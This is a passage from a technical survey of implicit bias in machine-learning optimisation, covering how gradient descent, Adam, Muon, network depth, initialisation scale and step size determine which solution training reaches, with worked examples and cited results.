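The single input $(1,2)$, now with label $+1$, shows how slow this is. Take the loss $e^{-u}$ and very small steps, and let $T$ be the step size times the number of steps. From $(1,0)$, the weights are

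$$w(T) = (1,0) + \tfrac{1}{5}\log\!\big(1 + 5T/e\big)\,(1,2).$$

The maximum-margin direction is $(1,2)$, and the start is 63 degrees away from it. At $T = 10^6$ the loss has fallen to $2 \times 10^{-7}$, but the direction is still 7.4 degrees off. At $T = 10^{12}$ it is 3.9 degrees off. As in regression, the leftover part of the start, $(0.8, -0.4)$, never disappears; it only becomes smaller relative to the growing weights. In general the loss falls like $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls like $1/\log t$ for almost all data sets. The starting weights therefore don't affect the limiting direction, but they can noticeably affect any run of realistic length.

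Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow improvement explains why continuing to train can help after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory accounts for the loss rising as the error fell, because growing weights increase the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes, which gives them a higher loss. But most of the improvement came before the network fitted every training example. From epoch 400, when training error was 0.07%, to epoch 4,000, the held-out error fell by only 0.2 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the growing margin helps, and the theorem does not cover the whole of a convolutional network.

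Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result holds for a wide family of losses with light tails but fails for heavier ones. They also proved that, with the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks can speed up convergence from $1/\log t$ to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$.

### How the update determines the norm

Gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign descent are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. They differ in how they measure length. With Euclidean length, the best step goes straight down the slope, as in gradient descent. If the length of a step is the largest change to any single weight, changing the other weights by the same amount doesn't make the step longer. The best step therefore changes every weight by that amount, each in the direction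 that lowers the loss, as sign descent does. If the length is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope, as coordinate descent does.

For separable data and exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent reaches the maximum margin in whichever norm defines its steps. This holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough. Regression has no such general rule. In the one-example problem, the directions are again $(1,2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$.

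Adam, a standard algorithm for training large networks, is close to sign descent. It updates each weight by

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j} + \varepsilon},$$

where $m_j$ is a running average of the slope for that weight, $v_j$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the slope changes slowly, $m_j/\sqrt{v_j}$ is close to $+1$ or $-1$. One would therefore expect Adam to maximise the margin in the max norm, which is the size of the largest weight. Researchers have proved this for linear models with $\varepsilon = 0$ and a shrinking step size. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, extend it to a constant step size, on the condition that the slope settles into a fixed direction with no zero entries. For linear networks with more than two layers, they prove that a constant step size leaves no such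 fixed norm.

In practice $\varepsilon$ is not zero, which changes the eventual result. Once the slopes are much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the denominator is almost constant and Adam becomes ordinary gradient descent, which leads to the Euclidean maximum margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes when Adam uses all the data at each step. If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the number of steps before the updates start to follow the slope grows like $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^2$. But the classifier already has large weights by then, and turning it towards the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ therefore multiplies the number of steps before the updates change by about 4, and the number needed to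 turn the classifier by some power of 10,000.

Fan and Szepesvári checked this on eight synthetic data sets. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-11}$, more than 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had become almost proportional to the slope. This may explain why, in an earlier experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam did not reach the Euclidean maximum margin after two million epochs on a small data set.

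Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets where Adam without $\varepsilon$ reaches the Euclidean maximum-margin solution if it uses one example per step, but the max-norm solution if it uses all the examples. Sign descent with momentum reaches the max-norm solution at any batch size. For AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the limit can depend on the starting point and step size. AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of the running sum of its squares, and because this sum stays finite, early steps have a permanent effect.

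Muon, a newer algorithm for training language models, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. In its ideal form, it replaces the gradient matrix $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ with $UV^{\top}$, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix, and it leads to the maximum margin in that norm. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ using five rounds of a polynomial and a stabilising constant of $10^{-7}$. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that in linear classification this approximate version instead reaches the maximum margin in the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean norm of all the matrix entries.

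They illustrate the difference with a single example whose input is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. The Frobenius solution has diagonal entries 0.4 and 0.2, while the spectral solution has $1/3$ and $1/3$. Gradient descent and sign descent, respectively, would give the same values for the vector $(2,1)$. Near zero, each round of Muon's polynomial multiplies its input by 3.4445. When the slope is tiny, five rounds multiply it by about 485, so the update is proportional to the slope, as in gradient descent.

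This theorem has little bearing on practical training runs. The approximation is accurate only when the norm of the slope is well below $10^{-7}/485$, or about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. For logistic loss without momentum, with inputs of length up to 1, the theorem also requires a step size below about $8 \times 10^{-10}$, far smaller than anyone would use. Like the result for Adam, it describes a limit that training may never come near. The spectral norm could still better predict where a run of ordinary length ends.

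### When the preferred norm helps

Knowing which norm an algorithm minimises does not show that its solution will predict well. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between optimisers. For classification, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard bounds guarantee a low error rate for predictors with a large margin. Gradient descent finds the predictor with the largest margin the data allow, but that margin may be small. Fan and Szepesvári add that Adam's late turn towards the Euclidean solution can raise or lower test error, depending on the data.

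In the one-example problem, gradient descent started from zero recovers the true weights if they are $(1,2)$. If they are $(0, 2.5)$, it predicts 1 for the input $(1,0)$ when the correct answer is 0. Larger examples show which problems suit each algorithm.

Suppose 1,000 thermometers measure the same temperature, each with an independent error of about 0.1 degrees, and the only training example is a day when the temperature was 1 degree. Gradient descent from zero spreads the weight over all the thermometers, so their errors largely cancel, and it predicts about 0.99 on another day at 1 degree. Coordinate descent uses only the thermometer with the highest reading on the training day, typically about 1.32 degrees. It fits the training example by giving that thermometer a weight of about 0.76, so on the second day it predicts about 0.76, with a typical random error of 0.08. Gradient descent's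 minimum-norm solution predicts well here because the useful information is spread evenly over the inputs.

Now suppose the 1,000 inputs are independent normal random numbers with mean zero, the target equals one of them, and there are 100 training examples. The minimum-norm solution is the part of the true weights that is a linear combination of the training examples' input vectors. These vectors span only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, so on average this part has a tenth of the squared length of the true weights. Gradient descent from zero fits every training example, but its mean squared error on new examples is about 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

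Coordinate descent almost always solves this problem exactly. The input that equals the target nearly always has the steepest slope at the start. Raising its weight shrinks all the training errors by the same factor, so its slope remains the steepest until the weight reaches 1 and the model is correct on every possible input.

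## Which solution gradient descent picks in deep networks

Gradient descent can also find the one input that matters among 1,000, on the same data and with the same loss, if each weight of the linear model becomes a difference of two squares:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \beta_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2.$$

In a diagonal linear network, training changes the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$, which determine the coefficients $\beta_i$. The network can express the same functions as a linear model, so any difference in the solution comes from gradient descent updating $u_i$ and $v_i$ rather than updating $\beta_i$ directly.

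### How the starting size determines the norm

Suppose every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same size $\alpha$, which makes the output zero. Most results below assume gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The slope of the loss for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$ itself, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. In the earlier problem with the single input $(1,2)$ and target 5, this gives

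$$\beta_1 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(2s), \qquad \beta_2 = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(4s),$$

where $\sinh z = (e^z - e^{-z})/2$ and $s$ grows from zero until the output reaches 5.

If $\alpha$ is large, a tiny $s$ is enough. For small $z$, $\sinh z$ is close to $z$, so $\beta_2$ is about twice $\beta_1$ and training ends near $(1,2)$, as in an ordinary linear model. If $\alpha$ is small, $s$ has to become large. $\beta_2$ then grows much faster than $\beta_1$, so training ends near $(0, 2.5)$, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The table gives the final coefficients for this network and for a deeper one that uses cubes instead of squares.

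| Starting size $\alpha$ | Final coefficients, squares | Final coefficients, cubes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.000, 2.000) | (1.000, 2.000) |
| 1 | (0.925, 2.038) | (0.858, 2.071) |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.423) | (0.006, 2.497) |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.492) | (0.000008, 2.500) |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the rule for any number of examples. Like the weights of a linear model that starts at zero, the transformed coefficients $\text{arcsinh}(\beta_i/2\alpha^2)$ always remain a linear combination of the training inputs. These are also the slopes of the function

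$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \sum_i \alpha^2\, q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\text{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2},$$

so the final coefficients minimise $Q_\alpha$ among all those that fit the data. For coefficients far below $\alpha^2$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$ and $Q_\alpha$ acts like the sum of squares. Far above $\alpha^2$, $q(z)$ is about $|z|\log|z|$. When $\alpha$ is tiny, the logarithm is nearly the same for all the coefficients that matter, which leaves the sum of absolute values.

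The difference is large when few inputs matter. With $d$ independent normal inputs, $r$ of which affect the target, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $r \log d$ to generalise well, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs a number proportional to $d$.

The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when the weights are large. In the one-example problem, doubling the starting weights attached to the first input moves the large-$\alpha$ solution from $(1,2)$ to $(2.5, 1.25)$ but leaves the small-$\alpha$ solution at $(0, 2.5)$. In this model, runs with different starting weights therefore end at nearly the same function if the starting scale is small enough.

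Training is slow from a very small starting scale $\alpha$, because the gradient is zero when every weight is zero. The time needed to move away from zero grows like $\log(1/\alpha)$ when the model squares its weights and like $1/\alpha$ when it cubes them. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest starting scale at which the model still generalises.

### How small the start has to be

Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, proved how quickly the final coefficients approach the ones with the smallest sum of absolute values, when that solution is unique. Measuring the error as the sum of the absolute differences, and writing $D$ for the depth (2 for squares, 3 for cubes), they found that for small $\alpha$

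$$\text{error} \propto \alpha^{2(1-\varrho)} \ \text{ if } D = 2, \qquad \text{error} \propto \alpha^{D} \ \text{ if } D \ge 3.$$

They proved upper and lower bounds with these exponents, so the rates cannot be improved. For $D=2$, earlier upper bounds shrank only as $1/\log(1/\alpha)$ or as an unspecified power of $\alpha$.

The constant $\varrho$ depends on the data and is at least 0 and less than 1. Any change to the coefficients that leaves every training output the same reduces the non-zero coefficients of the ideal solution by some amount and moves the zero ones by some amount, and $\varrho$ is the largest ratio of that reduction to that movement. In the one-example problem, the change $(2,-1)$ reduces the second coefficient by 1 and moves the first by 2, so $\varrho = 1/2$. The error should then be proportional to $\alpha$, and in the table, starting ten times smaller does make the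 first coefficient about ten times smaller.

If $\varrho$ is 0.95, reducing the error tenfold requires making $\alpha$ smaller by a factor of $10^{10}$. Noise in the targets can push $\varrho$ this close to 1. A little noise did so in Matt and Stöger's simulations, which used 60 examples with 300 inputs each, of which five mattered. At depth 2, the solution was less accurate than the one with the smallest sum of absolute values even at $\alpha^2 = 10^{-7}$, but deeper networks matched its accuracy with a much larger initialisation.

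An explicit penalty on the squared weights would have a different effect. For a network of depth $D$, it favours a small sum of $|\beta_i|^{2/D}$, so the preferred solution changes with depth. Gradient flow on squared loss approaches the solution with the smallest sum of $|\beta_i|$ at every depth from 2 up, and greater depth only makes it approach faster. In a linear model, gradient flow ends at the weights closest to the start that fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues computed the measure that this rule would minimise and found that it differs from $Q_\alpha$, so the rule does not hold in these networks.

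### Matrix factorisation and low rank

Matrix completion means filling in the missing entries of a table, such as viewers' ratings of films. It is possible only if the table has some structure, usually low rank. A matrix of rank one is a pattern made by multiplying one column by one row, and a matrix of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ such patterns. The singular values of a matrix are the strengths of its patterns, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values.

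In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) wrote an unknown matrix as $X = UU^\top$ and ran gradient descent on $U$. In one experiment they tried to recover a 50-by-50 symmetric matrix of rank 2 from 300 linear measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 independent entries, and $U$ was large enough to produce a matrix of any rank. Gradient descent directly on $X$ fitted the measurements but recovered the matrix badly, whereas gradient descent on $U$ recovered it well when it took small steps from a start close to zero.

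They conjectured that, as the step size and initial values approach zero, gradient descent on $U$ finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. If these matrices are all diagonal, the problem reduces to a diagonal network, and the nuclear norm becomes the sum of absolute values.

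Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied products of $N$ matrices and worked out how each singular value $\sigma_r$ changes during training:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\, g_r.$$

Here $g_r$ is the rate at which the loss falls as pattern $r$ gets stronger. With a single matrix ($N=1$), the speed does not depend on $\sigma_r$. With two matrices it is proportional to $\sigma_r$, and with three to $\sigma_r^{4/3}$, so stronger patterns grow faster. The formula assumes that neighbouring matrices start in balance ($W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$), which is approximately true when all the matrices start close to zero.

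For example, suppose two patterns start with strength 0.001 and $g$ is always twice as large for the first as for the second. When the first reaches strength 1, the second has reached 0.032 with two matrices and 0.006 with three. If both start at $10^{-6}$ instead, the second has reached only 0.001 with two matrices. If the first few patterns are enough to fit the data, the errors disappear before the other patterns have grown, and the result is close to low rank.

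Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, gradient descent recovered the true matrix at every depth tested, and this matrix also had the smallest nuclear norm. With few entries, it found matrices with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank (a smooth version of rank), especially at depths 3 and 4. These deeper factorisations also recovered the missing entries more accurately. Minimising the nuclear norm would not explain these results, which cast doubt on the 2017 conjecture.

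### Cases where no norm describes the choice

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) disproved the conjecture with a 4-by-4 example in which the six observed entries are all either 1 or 100. A rank-2 matrix fits them with a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient flow from an infinitesimally small starting point ends at a rank-1 matrix with a nuclear norm of 20,002, in which some of the missing entries are 10,000. Which of the two predicts the missing entries better depends on the true matrix.

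The example still allowed for the possibility that some other norm described the choice. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, ruled this out with an even smaller problem, a 2-by-2 matrix with one missing entry:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Keeping any norm of the matrix small keeps $x$ bounded, and the nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest at $x = 0$. The determinant is $-1$ whatever $x$ is, so the rank is always 2. But as $x$ grows, one singular value approaches $x$ and the other approaches $1/x$, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1.

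Razin and Cohen proved that when gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices fits these entries, $x$ grows towards infinity with probability at least one half over the random start. The equation for singular values suggests why. A singular value close to zero barely moves, so it cannot pass through zero, and the determinant of $W$ keeps its starting sign. If that sign is positive, then throughout training

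$$W_{11}W_{22} > W_{12}W_{21}.$$

As the two off-diagonal entries approach 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, $W_{11}$ must grow without limit. When $W_{22}$ is 0.01, $W_{11}$ must be about 100 or more. If the determinant starts negative, nothing forces $W_{11}$ to grow. Two runs with different seeds can therefore produce very different values for the same missing entry, even though both fit the observed entries.

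Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the choice better than a small norm. They found a similar preference in experiments on tensors, arrays with more than two dimensions, whose factorisations correspond to a certain kind of non-linear network. But in matrix factorisation, neither rank nor any single norm predicts the solution in every case. Arora and colleagues constructed commuting measurements for which gradient flow, started from a small multiple of the identity matrix, ends at the rank-2 diagonal matrix with entries $1, 1, 0, \dots, 0$. Changing the entries in positions $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ from 0 to 1 would fit the measurements equally well and reduce the rank to 1.

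### Margins in homogeneous networks

For classification there is a more general theorem, which covers many non-linear networks. A network is homogeneous of degree $D$ if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c^D$. An example is a ReLU network with $D$ layers and no biases. Its normalised margin on examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ is

$$\gamma(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i f_w(x_i)}{\|w\|^D}.$$

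Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow with exponential or logistic loss. Once the loss is low enough for every training example to be classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The weights keep growing, as in linear classification, and any direction they settle into leads to a stationary point of the problem

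$$\min_w \|w\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_w(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction converges for a broad class of such networks.

A stationary point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, is guaranteed to have the largest margin in a linear model but not in a network. One counterexample has two training inputs, $(1, -0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 1)$, both with label $+1$, and a network with two ReLU units and no biases. At the start, each unit has a positive output weight and responds to a different one of the two inputs. Each unit then learns only from its own input, and because the inputs have a negative inner product, this never makes it respond to the other. The normalised margin approaches 0.251. A single unit that responds to both inputs would achieve 0.318,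 but gradient flow cannot reach that solution from this start. Ordinary random weights produce such a start with positive probability.

The theorem also shows that the loss function can affect which solution gradient descent reaches. In a diagonal network of depth $D$, the smallest weights that produce given coefficients $\beta_i$ have a squared length equal to the sum of $|\beta_i|^{2/D}$. Classification with logistic loss therefore favours a small value of that sum, whereas regression from small initial weights favours a small sum of $|\beta_i|$ at every depth of 2 or more.

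### Two training regimes

The effect of the starting scale in diagonal networks is one case of a more general pattern. Close to its starting weights $w_0$, any smooth network is approximately a linear model:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w_0}(x) + (w - w_0)\cdot \nabla_w f_{w_0}(x).$$

The slopes $\nabla_w f_{w_0}(x)$ act as the inputs of this linear model and are called its features. The network is in the kernel (or lazy) regime if the weights move so little that the features hardly change, and in the rich (or feature-learning) regime if the features change substantially and adapt to the data.

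In a homogeneous network of degree $D$, multiplying the starting weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the features by $\alpha^{D-1}$. To change the output by a given amount, the weights then need to move about $1/\alpha^{D-1}$ as far, or about $1/\alpha^D$ as far relative to their size. In the one-example problem with squares, no weight changes by more than about 0.5% when $\alpha = 10$, but one grows about sixteenfold when $\alpha = 0.1$.

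In the kernel regime, the theory of linear models applies directly. With squared loss, gradient descent reaches the interpolating solution closest to its starting point, using a distance between functions that depends on the network's features. The architecture and starting weights fix those features before training uses any labels, so the network can generalise well only if its initial features suit the task. In the rich regime, gradient descent can favour sparse or low-rank solutions. Woodworth and colleagues point out that, for diagonal networks, no fixed set of features produces the same preference.

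Starting with very large weights is an artificial way to reach the kernel regime, because the signals inside the network become enormous even if units are paired so that they cancel and the final output starts at zero. Increasing the width is more natural. Woodworth and colleagues analysed a product of two random matrices whose shared inner dimension is the width $k$. If $\sigma$ is the typical size of the product's entries at the start, the regime depends on $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $k = 10{,}000$ this is 10, which is closer to the kernel regime, while $\sigma = 0.01$ and $k = 100$ give 0.1, which is closer to the rich one. They proved this for commuting measurements, and their experiments on matrix completion showed the same pattern.

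In their experiments with deep non-linear networks, the standard starting scales were at the edge of the kernel regime. If this holds widely, neither the kernel limit nor the small-scale limit describes ordinary networks accurately, and the details of the starting distribution may matter more than they do at a very small scale. It is hard to credit either gradient descent or the architecture alone for the solution, because the same gradient rule favours small squares, small absolute values or low rank, depending on how the weights combine and how large they are at the start.

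### Grokking and the choice of norm

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for many more steps, and then improves sharply. This is called grokking, and researchers first saw it in small algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic. Some explain it as a late shift from the kernel regime to the rich regime. Others attribute it to weight decay, which can slowly shrink the weights after the network fits the data.

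In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) asked when the last small reduction in training error brings a large improvement on new data. With squared loss and no weight decay, gradient descent stops moving once it fits every example exactly, so any late improvement must come while a little training error remains. They analysed linear regression with a penalty of adjustable strength. As the penalty weakens, training error falls to zero and the solution becomes the smallest-norm solution that fits the data exactly.

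The result depends on whether the norm suits the target. Kur and colleagues considered norms of the form $(\sum_i |\beta_i|^r)^{1/r}$, which give the sum of absolute values at $r=1$ and the Euclidean norm at $r=2$. For $r$ between 1 and 2, with many more coefficients than examples and a sparse enough target, removing the last of the training error improves predictions. It helps more when $r$ is smaller and when fewer coefficients matter. At $r=1$, with noiseless data and exactly the critical number of examples, the improvement per unit of training error removed grows without bound as that error approaches zero. At $r=2$, removing the last of the error has no such benefit even without noise. With noise, it makes predictions worse at both $r=1$ and $r=2$.

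They also constructed a family of norms that mix the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value. Moving one parameter slightly across a threshold changes the solution from one that recovers a sparse target exactly to one with the same test error as always predicting zero. In the limit of large problems, the training error is zero on both sides of the threshold.

These theorems concern explicit penalties, so Kur and colleagues checked whether the pattern also held in diagonal networks trained by gradient descent, with 10,000 inputs and 2,000 examples. Smaller starting weights and sparser targets produced larger late improvements, as predicted. In small transformers trained on modular arithmetic, reducing the scale of the output had a similar effect.

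The transformer result is weaker evidence. Kur and colleagues trained the transformers with AdamW, a form of Adam with weight decay, so explicit regularisation may have contributed. They also did not identify a norm for the transformer or a representation in which its target is sparse. Their theory predicts how much test error improves as training error falls, but not how many steps this takes, and the delay is what makes grokking surprising.

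### What remains unproved for practical networks

The most precise results apply to networks whose output is linear in the input. They also assume tiny steps and, in most cases, starting weights that are equal, balanced or vanishingly small. Several identify the solution only by assuming that training reaches zero loss. The claim that gradient descent also favours low-complexity solutions in realistic non-linear networks is a conjecture, according to *Compressive Sensing*, a survey of sparse recovery and its links to deep learning (Chou, Maly and Rauhut, 2026).

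Woodworth and colleagues noted that, even for matrix factorisation, no one had managed a general analysis of the limit of small starting weights when the measurements do not commute. For non-linear networks trained with squared loss, none of these results provides a counterpart to $Q_\alpha$, a formula that identifies the function training will reach from given starting weights.

The margin theorem covers ReLU networks, but many practical networks are not exactly homogeneous, because they have biases, normalisation layers or skip connections. The theorem also describes a limit that training may approach very slowly, and it does not determine which stationary point a given run will reach or how much the margins of two runs can differ.

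The theorems above do not establish which measure of simplicity gradient descent favours when it trains a convolutional network on photographs, or that the correct labelling is simple by that measure.

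## The effects of step size, gradient noise and choice of optimiser

Most theorems about deep networks assume infinitely small steps computed on all the data. Real training uses finite steps, usually computed on random batches, and often an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. Each of these choices can rule out some interpolating solutions and so change which solution training reaches.

### The sharpest minimum a step size allows

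Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}Sw^2$, whose curvature is $S$ everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta S w_t = (1 - \eta S)\,w_t.$$

Each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta S$, where $S$ is the curvature. If $S$ is below $2/\eta$, this factor lies between $-1$ and 1, and the weight shrinks towards the minimum at zero. If $S$ is above $2/\eta$, the weight changes sign at every step and keeps growing. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvature 20, which equals $2/\eta$ when $\eta = 0.1$. With $\eta = 0.09$ the factor is $-0.8$, and after 50 steps the weight is about 1/70,000 of its starting size. With $\eta = 0.11$ the factor is $-1.2$, and the weight grows to about 9,100 times its starting size after 50 steps.

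With many weights, the same calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss therefore diverges if the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. A network's loss is roughly quadratic near most minima, so the step size limits which minima gradient descent can settle at.

The earlier network with output $w_1w_2x$, which has to output 1 when $x=1$, illustrates this. Its squared loss is $(w_1w_2-1)^2$, and Josz gives the sharpness at its minima as $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is 4 at $(1,1)$ and about 32 at $(4, 0.25)$. The table shows gradient descent with $\eta = 0.1$, starting right beside the sharp minimum.

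| Step | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.99 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3.90 | −0.28 | 4.44 |
| 4 | 3.79 | 1.36 | 17.26 |
| 5 | 2.65 | −1.78 | 32.89 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 0.05 |
| End | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.00 |

The run leaves the sharp minimum and ends at one with a sharpness of 4.7. With tiny steps it would have ended at about $(4.00, 0.25)$, because gradient flow never changes $w_1^2 - w_2^2$. A finite step multiplies this difference by $1 - 4\eta^2L$, where $L$ is the current loss, so a period of high loss brings the two weights closer in magnitude.

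Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, tested the limit on small networks. They trained with full batches and squared loss on 1,000 images from either FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) or two classes of CIFAR-10. The table gives the average sharpness of the solutions over five runs.

| Step size | Limit $2/\eta$ | Sharpness, FashionMNIST | Sharpness, CIFAR-10 |
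|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

Stability explains why no solution is sharper than the limit, but not why almost all solutions are so close to it. With $\eta = 0.1$, gradient descent could have settled at the flatter minima that larger steps found. Wu, Ma and E guessed that sharp minima greatly outnumber flat ones.

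### Training at the edge of stability

Tracking the sharpness during training suggests a different explanation. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full batches. The sharpness kept rising while it was below $2/\eta$, which is 200 for the step size they used, $\eta = 0.01$. When it reached 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, and the loss kept falling overall, with short rises.

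When the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. This behaviour, named the edge of stability, appeared across many architectures and tasks, though the sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with near-infinitesimal steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so only a step size below about 0.0009 would keep it from reaching the limit. Nobody has yet explained why the sharpness rises.

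This complicates the argument of Wu, Zhu and E (2017) that the loss surface leads random starts to flat minima. With tiny steps, the loss surface alone sets the path, and training moves into sharper and sharper regions. The finite step size limits this sharpening. Their comparison may still hold because it is relative, and a solution found by training with deliberately wrong labels can be sharper still.

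Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, set out why training does not diverge. Suppose the weights oscillate around an average position $\bar{w}$ along the steepest direction $u$, and are currently a distance $x$ away from it. The gradient there is

$$\nabla L(\bar{w} + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar{w}) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S(\bar{w}),$$

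where $S$ is now the sharpness, which varies from place to place. The middle term drives the oscillation and averages out, because $x$ keeps changing sign. The last term does not average out, because $x^2$ is never negative. Every step therefore includes a small step down the slope of the sharpness itself. When the sharpness passes $2/\eta$, the oscillation grows, this term gets stronger, and the sharpness falls until the oscillation dies down.

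Averaged over the oscillation, the weights follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right], \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, and the formula gives the only value of $\sigma^2$ that keeps the sharpness at exactly $2/\eta$ while the loss is pushing it up. At the edge of stability, gradient descent in effect minimises the training loss while keeping the sharpness no higher than $2/\eta$, a limit set by the step size $\eta$.

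This "central flow" stayed close to gradient descent over long runs on several architectures, including small transformers, while ordinary gradient flow drifted away. The derivation is heuristic and covers only full-batch training of smooth networks, so it excludes networks with ReLU units. The experiments were also small, with at most 1,000 training examples from four CIFAR-10 classes or a number-sorting task.

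### The loss that finite steps follow

Finite steps have a weaker effect even when training is stable. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, worked it out by asking which smooth path gradient descent really follows. If the weights follow gradient flow on $L$ for a time $\eta$, they reach

$$w - \eta\,\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,H\,\nabla L + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. Gradient descent takes only the first two terms, so it lands at a point displaced from the flow by $-\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L$. The slope of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, so gradient flow produces the same displacement if the loss is replaced by

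$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\|\nabla L(w)\|^2.$$

Finite steps thus act, to this order, like a penalty on steep slopes.

For the one-weight quadratic, the modified flow approximates gradient descent well when $\eta S$ is small but not when it is large. With $\eta S = 0.2$, a gradient step multiplies the weight by 0.800, ordinary flow by 0.819 and the modified flow by 0.803. With $\eta S = 2.1$, the three factors are $-1.1$, 0.122 and 0.014. Gradient descent now oscillates across the minimum, and neither flow can reproduce this because a flow can't cross the minimum.

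Barrett and Dherin report that the effect steers training towards flat minima with low test error. But Cohen, Damian and colleagues found that most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises at the edge of stability, where the modified loss fails. Below the edge, using the modified loss made gradient flow only a slightly better approximation of gradient descent.

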